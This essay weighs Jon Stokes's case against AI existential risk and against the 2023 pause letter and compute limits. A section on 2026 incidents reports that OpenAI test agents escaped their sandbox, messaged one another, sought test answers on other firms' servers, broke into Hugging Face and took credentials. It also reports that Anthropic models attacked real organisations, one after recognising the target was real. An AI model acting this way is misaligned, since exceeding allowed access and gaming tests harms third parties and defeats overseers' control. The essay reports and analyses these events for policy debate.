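# Jon Stokes's case against the existential-risk view of AI and its policy programme

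## Jon Stokes and the view he opposes

Jon Stokes is an American software engineer and technology writer who co-founded the technology news site Ars Technica. In 2021 he started a newsletter about AI, where he has rejected both the claim that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity and the policies that people who believe it want governments to adopt. This danger is usually called existential risk, or x-risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. Stokes (2023) called the people who fear it "x-riskers" and their fears "sci-fi nonsense" in *AI Safety*, an essay from 30 March that year. He did expect somebody to connect a poorly understood system to something important and kill a lot of people, but he wanted the technology built faster anyway.

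### Career

Stokes wrote about computer hardware before he wrote about AI. *Inside the Machine* (Stokes, 2006) is a 320-page explanation of microprocessors for general readers, from arithmetic instructions to the Intel chips then on sale. He was Ars Technica's senior editor for processors at the time. He had studied computer engineering at Louisiana State University and then earned two master's degrees at Harvard Divinity School. Half of his 2023 essay on AI is about tribes and allegiances, and he calls that half an ethnography.

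The dates of Stokes's posts matter to anyone who wants to know what he thinks now. In September 2025, the newsletter's front page listed no posts between 30 June 2023 and 5 April 2025. The posts just before that gap include pieces on policy, such as "How To Regulate AI, If You Must". Most of the later ones are about how language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) reason and how to get useful work out of them.

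By then he was building a business on such models. New York Encounter's speaker biography, *Jon Stokes*, lists him as co-founder and chief product officer of Symbolic AI, which makes AI tools for publishers. He founded it in 2024 with Devin Wenig, a former chief executive of eBay. The company announced in a press release, *Symbolic.ai Partners with News Corp to Deploy AI Publishing Platform* (2026), that News Corp would start using its product at Dow Jones Newswires. The software transcribes audio, extracts information from documents, checks facts and passes each task to whichever AI model suits it best. Stokes therefore now has a commercial interest in capable models staying easy to get, but the company cannot explain the 2023 essays, which predate it.

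Stokes is also a long-standing supporter of gun rights, and his writing on guns bears on his writing about AI. After the Newtown school shooting he reported for Wired on the AR-15, the semi-automatic rifle central to American arguments over gun control. *Why I “Need” an AR-15* (Stokes, 2016) appeared two days after a gunman murdered dozens of people at a nightclub in Orlando. In it, he argued that the AR-15 is more a loose collection of standards than a model of rifle. Owners can swap the barrel, the calibre and nearly everything else, so a ban on "the AR-15" has no definite target. He did think that a man whom the FBI had interviewed three times should never have had a weapon, and he proposed "shooter control" in place of gun control. *What I'm Reading* (2019), a post on a blog about gun culture, links him with Open Source Defense, a gun-rights group whose founders include several people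 from the technology industry. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Stokes compared this with a demand to ban assault weapons, because he thought both proposals depended on how their targets were defined.

### The argument for existential risk

The people Stokes argues against start from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found definitions of AGI ranging from human-level intelligence, through economically useful kinds of thinking, to a new form of superintelligent life. Stokes's opponents have the upper end of that range in mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills*, expects AI to do approximately everything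 better than people can, within the lifetimes of people now living. Their argument depends on an expectation about that strong.

Mowshowitz also thinks that sincere disagreements about AI are usually disagreements about what AI will be able to do. Stokes doesn't fit that rule well. In March 2023 he speculated that OpenAI might, with GPT-5, "possibly rocket" into a regime that looked much more like superhuman AGI, yet he still dismissed the predictions of doom. He sounded more doubtful in September 2025, when he published "Why I Am Agnostic About AGI & ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He wrote there that nobody knows whether such systems are possible or when they might come. In the opening lines, which the newsletter directory Reletter reproduces on its *jonstokes.com* page, he says he always tells people he is "extremely skeptical" that they are close, but immediately calls this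 a "tribal" sort of answer.

If such a system does arrive, its makers will have to give it the right goals, and nobody knows how to do that dependably. Engineers train a language model on huge amounts of text and reward the answers they like, rather than writing its goals in directly. The result is a fairly stable character whose traits they cannot trace to any particular input. *AI Safety Manual*, a newcomer's survey of the field, describes the work as trial and error. Developers cannot guarantee what preferences training will produce, so they test the model, find where it misbehaves and adjust the training. This process will miss any fault that appears only once the system has powers it lacked in the laboratory.

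X-riskers argue that a badly aimed system would be lethal, not merely useless, because very different final goals share many of the same intermediate ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea instrumental convergence. A system set on proving theorems will prove more of them with more computers, and one set on raising a company's profits can do more with more money. Neither can achieve its goal if somebody switches it off or rewrites that goal. Almost any goal, then, if a system pursues it competently enough, gives the system reason to gather resources and resist correction. On this view, the system could kill people without hating them, because they depend on those resources and would be the ones correcting it.

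This reasoning predates today's language models, and some researchers who take the risk seriously doubt how well it applies to them. They argue that a model that learns from the recorded thoughts of mostly decent people may pick up much of their decency. They think the problem remains, but that the older arguments are a poor guide to how hard it is.

The step from a dangerous system to extinction rests on the claim that there will be no second attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that now works on the dangers of AI, made this claim in TIME on 29 March 2023. In other fields, he argued, people fail, learn from it and try again, but if the first serious failure of a superhuman AI kills everyone, nobody is left to learn. Success on the "first really critical try" is therefore an extraordinary thing to ask of any science. He wrote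 that if the field were held to the standards of rigour that engineers apply to an ordinary road bridge, all of it would have to close the next day. His argument has force because developers train models by trial and error, and on his account they could not recover from a serious error with a superhuman AI.

How much practice developers get first depends on the speed of progress. In *AI Safety* Stokes defines a fast takeoff as a sudden leap from existing systems to a "godlike AGI" that leaves no time to prepare. In a slow takeoff, progress stays steady and predictable for a long time, and society adjusts to new abilities as they appear. Developers could then study many small failures before any large one, which somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's point. An x-risker can reply that developers may learn little about strong systems from the failures of weak ones. Critics of the AI companies fear a fast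 takeoff, and Stokes notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a podcast interview that he feared one too and wanted to avoid it.

### Near-certainty and serious possibility

Yudkowsky holds nearly the strongest form of the argument. He wrote in the Time article that he expects everybody on Earth to die if anyone builds a superhuman AI under conditions like today's, and he called this the obvious outcome. The article's title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, responded to the pause letter, which asked for a break of at least six months. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armies. States would track the specialised chips and set a limit on computing power that would fall over the years. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should be ready to destroy the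 cluster by airstrike. He wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to stop such runs.

The next day, Stokes summarised this as the leader of a wing of the x-risk movement "calling for airstrikes on datacenters". He was right about the airstrikes but left out the treaty. Yudkowsky's defenders complained that such summaries might make readers think he wanted somebody to go out and bomb laboratories, when he had asked states to enforce an agreement much as they do for nuclear and biological weapons. That comparison has limits, because states rarely start wars even over breaches of arms treaties, and Yudkowsky's airstrikes could hit a country that had never signed the agreement.

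Many people accept the same argument with far less confidence. The argument can be divided into four claims: AI surpasses people, its makers fail to give it the right goals, it seeks power and resists correction, and humanity gets no chance to recover. Someone who gives each claim a probability of 97 per cent, assuming the ones before it, gets about an 89 per cent chance of doom, while someone who gives each 50 per cent gets about 6 per cent. Yudkowsky distrusts such calculations because he thinks people who split a prediction into stages tend to set the probability of each stage too low, but this one does show how widely estimates can differ among people who accept the same reasoning.

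A 6 per cent chance that everyone dies is still worrying. The moderate view is an estimate of the odds, and it does not imply any one policy. Some who put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent argue that governments should do much the same as they would if it were 50. Others share the worry but reject Yudkowsky's remedy, because a nuclear war over AI would itself be a catastrophe and would probably make later cooperation harder.

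### Stokes's map of the camps

Stokes often refers to two movements when he describes the dispute. Effective altruism (EA) tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and has been a major funder of work on x-risk. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) holds that people should speed up AI progress. Stokes identified himself with e/acc in 2023. He also said that if he met people from both sides at a party, he could not tell them apart by their looks or by asking them about anything other than AI.

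Stokes calls anyone who expresses some worry about AI safety a "safetyist", and he sorts safetyists by what they fear. The "language police", among whom he put the AI critic Gary Marcus, worry about offensive output, disinformation and phishing. The "Chernobylists", among whom he included the writer David Chapman and himself, worry about what happens when people connect models they do not understand to critical systems or weapons. He first described the x-riskers, of whom Yudkowsky is the best known, as "absolutely convinced" that humanity is doomed the moment an AGI appears. He observed that the language police and the x-riskers were old enemies in the culture war but had, for the time being, both come to want AI regulated or slowed down.

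Stokes's last two camps are the "Boomers" and the "Intelligence Deniers". Boomers, who can be of any age, fit AI into whatever political quarrel they already had. Those on the left see it as a new instrument of capitalist control, and those on the right as an instrument of "woke" capital, or possibly something demonic. Intelligence Deniers regard "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for statistical trickery and the measurement of intelligence as a racist project. Stokes named the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, though he credited Gebru with having raised important issues in AI ethics. These are an opponent's labels, and few of the people he applies them to would accept the description. They do reflect a real division, since Marcus promoted the pause letter and Bender attacked it, though an outsider might have called both "AI critics".

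Stokes counts as both a safetyist, because of his fears, and an accelerationist, because of his remedy. Chapman, who shares the fear, wanted AI development to slow down, while Stokes wanted to keep building and to use AI to contain the chaos that AI progress creates. He put off defending that choice, calling it "a debate for another day". Later in the same essay he forecast that everyone would end up either in e/acc or in a crusade against thinking machines, which would put him and Chapman, his fellow Chernobylist, on opposite sides.

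At 11:30 that morning, Central time, Stokes added a note to the essay accepting as valid an objection to his definition of the x-riskers. He wrote that certain and instant doom was an extreme position, though a prominent one, and that many who call themselves x-riskers see only a significant possibility of doom, which they think is large enough to justify stopping or slowing work on AGI. He left the original definition in place above the note and also kept the phrase "sci-fi nonsense". The concession makes his task harder. An argument that doom is far from certain counts against Yudkowsky's view, but a person who already puts the odds at one in ten will want a reason to think they are much lower.

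## Stokes's case against predictions of doom, and the accidents he does fear

Stokes answers predictions of doom mostly with an argument about evidence. In March 2023 he pointed out that nobody who worried about AGI had ever seen one. People who want to ban assault weapons have at least seen rifles they would call assault weapons, whereas people who argue about AI safety have to imagine the machine before deciding whether it is a friend or an enemy. He thinks that decision is close to a reflex, so two people can argue about AGI for a long time while reacting to different pictures of it. In *AI Safety* he admitted some sympathy for critics who saw the worriers as boys frightening each other with ghost stories round a campfire.

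Stokes illustrates the problem with an invented conversation. An x-risker gets a chatbot to explain how to rob a bank, then asks Stokes to imagine a stronger one explaining how to build a nuclear bomb. Stokes replies that the bank robbery instructions are no good, since nobody could become a successful bank robber by following them. The x-risker asks him to imagine that they did work. Stokes answers that if they are only imagining, they could equally imagine an AI that loves people and tells them how to live forever. "Why imagine Dionysus and not, say, Apollo?" When the x-risker returns to nuclear weapons, Stokes offers some pictures of the rapper Snoop Dogg that he made with AI as proof that the technology is a force for good. He is partly laughing at himself, because the pictures prove as little as the bank plan.

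### The machine nobody has met

People imagined this machine long before chatbots existed. In *Ways to think about AGI*, Evans recalls a story his grandfather published in 1946, in which a networked computer starts helpfully answering any request, including how best to rob a bank, and people panic until they work out what to unplug. *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, has some of Stokes's impatience. It traces both doom and optimism to the same fixation on AGI, and argues that generative AI is not an unintelligent human slowly getting smarter, which counts against Apollo as much as Dionysus.

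Still, people can have evidence about things they have never seen. Nobody had seen an atomic explosion in 1939, but physicists had measured how uranium splits and could start to calculate what a bomb might do. X-riskers have no comparable theory, only general reasoning about goals and whatever they can learn from weaker systems. That seems too little to support Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and Stokes is right to press the point, but it may be enough to support a worry.

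His answer about the bank robbery has aged badly, though it was a fair description of a chatbot in early 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers using attacks they had devised themselves, some of which exploited previously unknown flaws.

### Apollo and Dionysus

How easily people can imagine something is a poor guide to how likely it is. A burglar can picture a safe opening as easily as he can picture it staying shut, but nearly every combination he might dial will leave it shut. X-riskers think about an AI's possible goals in roughly this way. A system would have to care about people in the right way to turn out like Apollo, but if instrumental convergence holds, it could turn out like Dionysus with almost any other goal. Even Apollo would want laboratories and electricity, and would have some reason to stop anybody from switching it off before it had cured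 death.

So x-riskers do have an answer to Stokes's question, but it doesn't establish how probable Dionysus is. Unlike the burglar, who dials at random, developers train and test for behaviour they like, so most of the goals one could list may never come up. A system can also have a reason to seize resources and a stronger reason not to, if its training has made it care about permission. To get from "many goals favour taking power" to "this system will probably take power", x-riskers need evidence about the goals and habits that training produces, and in 2023 neither side had much of it.

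### Stokes's Law

The x-risker in the dialogue ends by arguing that AGI is like nuclear weapons, so it needs laws and expert committees as they do. Stokes jokingly proposed "Stokes's Law", under which the probability of a nuclear comparison approaches 1 as an online discussion of AI safety grows longer. He adapted it from Godwin's law, which is the same claim about comparisons with Hitler.

Stokes complains that comparing AGI to nuclear weapons never convinces anyone who wasn't already convinced. Nuclear weapons justify strict controls because everybody knows they can destroy cities. The dispute is about whether AGI could do anything similar, so an x-risker who makes the comparison is only restating the conclusion.

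This objection does not apply to some other uses of the comparison. An article in the Star Tribune predicts that if governments come to believe in a credible and near existential threat from AI, they will take effective control of the AI companies. Someone who finds the threat absurd could still accept this forecast, because it is about how governments behave. Yudkowsky's defenders similarly use the comparison with arms treaties to show how states might enforce a ban once they had accepted the need for one.

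Nuclear bombs are also an odd model for the x-riskers' case, because a bomb does what its designers calculated. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, discusses whether anyone can predict systems that developers have "grown" rather than "crafted". If nobody can, a better comparison might be a reactor whose operators don't understand it. Stokes himself makes that comparison when he uses the word "Chernobylist".

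### A 1 per cent chance

An x-risker can drop both the nuclear comparison and the claim of near-certainty and still have an argument. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million deaths, about the toll of the Second World War.

A reader made a version of this reply underneath Stokes's essay. The reader thought the Chernobylists were obviously right and that some AI Chernobyls were almost certain. But human extinction would be at least a million Chernobyls, the reader argued, so the possibility only had to be "not obviously dismissible" to be an extremely serious concern. The multiplication is sound. United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that the Chernobyl accident might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it, and 8 billion is two million times that. If this reasoning is correct, Stokes has to show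 that the probability of extinction is minute, not just low.

The weak point is the 1 per cent estimate, because there are no past cases of AGI to base it on, whereas an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss falls to 8,000 deaths, and no experiment can yet show which figure is closer to the truth. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) lists loss of control among the risks with only partial evidence, and gives this as the reason experts' predictions differ so much.

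A sum of expected deaths also has to include the deaths caused by caution, which makes the Apollo example relevant again. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If there were a 1 per cent chance that AGI would end those deaths, a year's delay would add 600,000 expected deaths. If the same delay cut the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it would prevent 8 million. Those numbers favour the x-risker, but the probabilities are invented, and a sceptic could choose others that favour going ahead.

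None of this makes the probability zero, and people can't always wait for better figures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill on the grounds that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. It argues that demanding evidence before acting can make that evidence harder to collect, particularly when the proposed rule would require companies to be more open.

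Stokes's later writing has the same problem. He was still optimistic in July 2025, when he and Julie Fredrickson published "Be Not Afraid", based on a talk in Wyoming meant to give an audience of farmers, academics and dissidents some hope about AI. That September, Stokes wrote that he doesn't tend to get worked up about AGI because nobody knows whether it is possible. This fits his argument about imagined machines better than "sci-fi nonsense" did. But if nobody knows, putting the danger near zero is overconfident too. Uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive is also no reason to think it would be safe if it did.

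### The accidents Stokes expects

Stokes himself fears deadly accidents that could happen without AGI. One could be a spectacular industrial accident, or a slow catastrophe that hardly anyone notices. His example of a slow catastrophe is a medical language model that gets certain drug interactions wrong.

The slow kind of accident could be harder to stop. Suppose a model advises on 100 million prescriptions a year and misses one lethal combination that occurs once in every 100,000. That would cause 1,000 deaths a year, scattered across many hospitals, where doctors might blame each one on the patient's illness. This fear also passes the test Stokes sets for the x-riskers, because people have seen industrial accidents and faulty software. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* lists unreliable AI among the things that already cause harm.

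Stokes treats the fear of accidents and the fear of extinction as rivals, and thinks only the fear of accidents is worth having. Yet both fears begin with people giving power to a system they don't understand. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between kinds of harm.

The distinction between the accidents Stokes fears and the doom he rejects isn't arbitrary. If a drug model starts killing patients, investigators can eventually trace the deaths and the hospital can switch the model off, whereas X-riskers fear a system that would interfere with such efforts. The distinction holds as long as people decide what a model has access to and the model doesn't work around them.

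### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's models did work around them. The company was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were supposed to have no internet access, and they had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. (Similarly, the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test for which its operators had disabled some protections.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents, meaning copies of a model working through tasks on their own, got online, left messages for one another and looked for the test answers on other companies' computers.

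Over several days in July they ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

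Stokes had worried about people connecting models to important systems. In this case OpenAI had tried to keep the models unconnected, but the models connected themselves. This is the strongest evidence so far against his neat separation of accidents from the x-riskers' concerns.

Some of the agents' behaviour also resembles what x-riskers predict. Agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group, although nobody had given them that goal. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment's limits had become more common during an earlier training run, and that the training had then reinforced them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that one OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May.

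Other details fit Stokes's case better. The agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Many agents had found the right answer days earlier and kept going because they were mistaken about how the test would be marked, so the break-in did nothing for their scores. They got in each other's way, and some refused to take part. They did not act like a single mind with a plan, but they still did plenty of damage.

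We learn less from the incident about resistance to correction. OpenAI named four patterns behind it: cheating for reward, persistence at tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from each other. Fighting to stay switched on was not among them. After the security team closed off the agents' first route to the internet in early July, agents found another within days, but this looks more like persistence at a task than self-defence. An x-risker could fairly say that the difference matters little to anyone trying to stop the agents.

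OpenAI later built a test of how often a model would compromise the systems around it, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This supports Stokes's belief that engineers can manage such dangers, though less so if stronger models learn to get round the same safeguards. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control.

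The news led Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations in the course of six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In the worst case, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, malicious code Claude had published ran on 15 real machines. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

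This is almost exactly the accident Stokes described. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. The company saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and called the episode closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to give models the right goals. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that interpretation, and some of its findings don't fit it well. The oldest of the three models recognised that its target was real and carried on attacking. The second suspected that its target was real, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only the newest stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic found this mildly encouraging but warned that three cases prove little.

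Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case at Anthropic on 10 September. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, added one at Meta and another in which OpenAI's agents hacked a German wiki. He compared the reports to cockroaches, suggesting that there are more to find. He is probably right, since Anthropic found its first three only when it went looking. But even a long list of break-ins would show only that models often get loose on computer networks. To cause extinction, they would have to keep power while people tried to take it back. Despite the incidents, the AI veteran Jerry Kaplan still rejected the predictions of doom in an October interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*.

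### Whether to slow down

The incidents are also relevant to Stokes's disagreement with his fellow Chernobylist David Chapman, who, according to Stokes, wants AI development to slow down. The obvious argument for slowing down is that understanding a model takes time, and companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones before anyone has finished.

Stokes thought AI was powerful but wanted to keep building it. He opened *How To Regulate AI, If You Must* (2023), which RealClearBooks republished, by calling AI "extremely powerful and entirely new to the human experience". That June he also ran a guest post about non-existential risks, whose title urged the government to "accelerate knowledge production". A related paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues that policymakers can't reduce AI's harms without knowing what they are, and can't find out unless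 people are free to use the technology widely.

Stokes proposed using AI to contain AI, and he can point to OpenAI's automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had not been running its monitors on these tests. Afterwards it paused some of its training to secure its research systems, as Chapman might have advised, and at the end of August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Wider public use would not have exposed the danger in time either, because OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

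## His objections to the 2023 pause letter and to limits on computing power

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory in the world to pause training. Stokes's main complaint was that nobody could tell which training runs the institute meant. OpenAI, by contrast, could pause some of its own training in 2026 because it knew which runs it wanted to stop.

The institute wanted laboratories to stop immediately, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time. All the key developers would have to take part, publicly and verifiably. If they didn't agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Meanwhile, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute wanted to halt only what it called a dangerous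 race towards ever-larger, unpredictable models, not AI development in general.

The letter also proposed measures that would outlast the pause: regulators devoted to AI, official tracking of capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, watermarks for AI-made material, legal liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. The signatories included Elon Musk and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Stokes called the plan "completely unserious" and was shocked by some of the names.

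### Four objections

Stokes's objections in *AI Safety* all start from the words "more powerful". He had heard Sam Altman say in an interview that OpenAI was not publishing GPT-4's parameter count (the number of values adjusted during training) because it was no longer a straightforward measure of ability. Altman attributed the improvement over GPT-3 to many small changes to the data, the training and the later fine-tuning. Stokes concluded that a government could cap parameters or chips and still miss large jumps in capability.

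A cap would also have to hold everywhere. Researchers working under it would look for methods that needed less computing power. Once those methods reached a country without a cap, somebody could combine them with enormous computing power, which might cause the fast takeoff that x-riskers feared.

Stokes also saw no way to police small advances, which can add up to a large one. He thought a government could stop them only by being "massively invasive". Finally, nobody yet knew how much more capable GPT-4 was than GPT-3, or at which tasks, and OpenAI was asking the public to help devise tests.

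He compared the letter to a demand that carmakers stop making faster cars until somebody works out what speed is and how to measure it, with inspectors making sure that nobody secretly makes faster cars in the meantime. A supporter might reply that laboratories could spend the six months measuring and explaining their models. Stokes answered that this work is itself critical to "gain-of-function" research, his borrowed term for work meant to make models more capable. He thought the demand made sense only as a call to stop all AI development, which the institute had said it did not want.

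### Training runs as a proxy

People can limit something they can't measure by limiting something measurable that usually goes with it. The institute had computing power in mind as such a proxy, and quoted OpenAI's own suggestion that leading developers might one day agree to limit the rate of growth of computing power used for new models. Engineers can estimate that computing power fairly well. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text.

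| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |

The research firm SemiAnalysis reported the GPT-4 figures in July 2023. By those figures, GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computing as GPT-3, so a regulator using this proxy could easily have told the two models apart.

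SemiAnalysis's estimates also contradict Stokes's guess about GPT-4's size. Anton Troynikov, whom Stokes had interviewed, speculated that GPT-4 might have no more parameters than GPT-3. Stokes went further and thought it was "probably a smaller model". SemiAnalysis estimated that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. GPT-4 uses only some of them for each token, but even that fraction is larger than the whole of GPT-3. Stokes could still be right that developers have other ways to make large gains, but GPT-4 was a poor example.

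About 20 minutes after publishing, Stokes also found in OpenAI's technical report that the company had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. He added this to his postscript as the answer to a puzzle about Altman's interview, but he did not revise his comparison with cars. The finding weakens that comparison, because engineers who can forecast a model's score on a coding test before they train it have a speedometer of sorts, though only for abilities they already know how to test.

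A better measure came in March 2025, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of the tasks that various models could complete with a 50% success rate. It measured length by the time a skilled person would need. The estimates were about nine seconds for GPT-3 and about five minutes for GPT-4. They are a decent answer to the question Stokes said nobody could answer, but they came two years after the letter.

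Estimates like these are still too rough for a rule that depends on small differences in ability. A pause requires only a cruder judgement, which regulators could probably have made even in 2023.

### Gains from better methods

Stokes's objection about scale has held up much better than his guess about GPT-4. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model at about GPT-4's level for $5.6 million, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts. By the rule of thumb, DeepSeek used about 15 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. If governments had capped training runs at GPT-4's size in March 2023, this model would have fallen well under the cap.

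The price is misleading, however, because, as *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, a commentary from early 2025, explains, it covers only the market cost of the computing used directly in that training run. DeepSeek also had to build its cluster of chips, pay its engineers and assemble the data. It then needed more computing to turn the model into R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

Still, a cap on the size of training runs could slow AI down considerably without stopping it, even if methods kept improving. Suppose the computing power in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, and better methods make each operation three times as useful, which is close to what Epoch AI estimated in 2024. Together they give a twelvefold gain each year. If governments froze the size of training runs, the threefold gain would remain, and developers would need about two years and three months to make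 what had been one year's progress. So Stokes was wrong that only a halt to all development would be coherent.

The benefit would shrink if methods began to improve faster, or if the cap drove more researchers to work on efficiency. Yudkowsky's proposal allowed for this with a limit that would fall over the years. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on Willison's blog, said in November 2023 that any such cap "won't age well" and compared it to limiting the number of transistors in electronics. Export limits meant for supercomputers had already failed to keep up with ordinary machines by 1999, when Apple advertised a desktop computer as fast enough for the US government to class it as a weapon.

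Small advances are harder for supporters of a cap to deal with. In *Import AI 421*, Clark describes a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI progress. The institute's draft treaty, published in November 2025, would restrict some kinds of AI research as well as large training runs. Stokes could fairly take this as support, since people who wanted a lasting limit found that they had to police ideas too. But researchers usually need chips to test whether a small idea works on a large model, so limits on chips would slow some of that research without anyone having to monitor it directly.

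Some supporters of the six-month pause had a more modest aim for it. Mowshowitz, whose *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* is broadly favourable, agreed that OpenAI and Google could go on collecting data, fine-tuning their models and adding tools to them, and he expected the pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress. He valued it because companies that had cooperated once, when little was at stake, might find it easier to do so again. This is a good reply to Stokes's charge of absurdity, though the letter's aims for the pause were much more ambitious. Mowshowitz also worried that the letter's standard of proof, under which developers should first be confident that a system's effects would be positive, was close to a de facto ban.

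In the end no major laboratory stopped. Musk had incorporated a new AI company earlier that same month.

### The case for controlling chips

If governments do want to limit AI, training is probably the easiest stage to restrict. Mowshowitz points out that training a large model is slow and expensive and takes specialised equipment, expertise and good data. A rogue group would find every other step fairly easy. People can copy a finished model in minutes, and a better training method may fit in an email.

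Chips are different because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips. A typical price for Nvidia's H100 in early 2025 was $25,000, so 25,000 of them would cost $625 million. The buyer would also need a large building and a lot of electricity.

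Even so, governments have found it hard to keep track of advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, but Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes smuggling as reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets. It is also hard to prove from a finished model which chips its developer used, which the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) calls a hurdle to enforcement. The paper found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls, and calculated that the company's methods could have achieved the reported results on the 2,048 permitted chips it said it used.

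One answer is to track the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make sellers equip exported AI chips with a way to verify their location. That August, Nvidia objected to building "kill switches" and back doors into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Location checks would not have to include either, though critics could reasonably worry that requiring them might lead to further controls.

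By 2026 the argument had widened to include whether the export controls were worth keeping. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) called on the government to abandon them, arguing that they fail in their aims and do serious unintended harm. Stokes's comparison with cars doesn't settle that question, because an inspector can count chips without knowing how capable the resulting model is.

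Another worry about limiting computing power is who would still have it. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues that strict controls would reserve the most powerful models for groups rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them. Such groups could become more powerful than any state. Someone who fears extinction may still prefer the controls, but this drawback is real and would grow the longer the controls lasted.

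### DeepSeek and methods found under a limit

American export controls partly test Stokes's warning about uneven limits, since they restrict chips in China but not in the United States. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (January 2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers there were learning to do more with less computing power. DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies with far more chips could adopt them. One commentator estimated that this had increased OpenAI's effective computing power more than tenfold.

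So methods developed under limits did spread to a place without them, much as Stokes had predicted, but no sudden leap to godlike AI followed. Researchers also look for efficient methods when nobody limits their chips, because efficiency saves money, so it's hard to know how much of DeepSeek's progress the controls caused. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Congress in 2025 that the view that DeepSeek showed the controls were failing had some merit. He rejected the conclusion that developers no longer needed advanced chips.

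Stokes also disagreed when the journalist Karen Hao wrote that DeepSeek had shown relentless scaling to be far from the best way to develop AI. He replied that R1 represented "a new type of scaling" and was "GPU-intensive" (GPUs are the chips used for AI). He was baffled that Nvidia's share price had fallen, because he thought R1 had shown GPUs to be more valuable than people realised.

This remark somewhat supports the case for controlling chips, since the more AI depends on them, the more a government can achieve by restricting them. It also exposes a gap in any rule based only on training, because a reasoning model uses much of its extra computing power while it answers, after the training run that a regulator would have measured.

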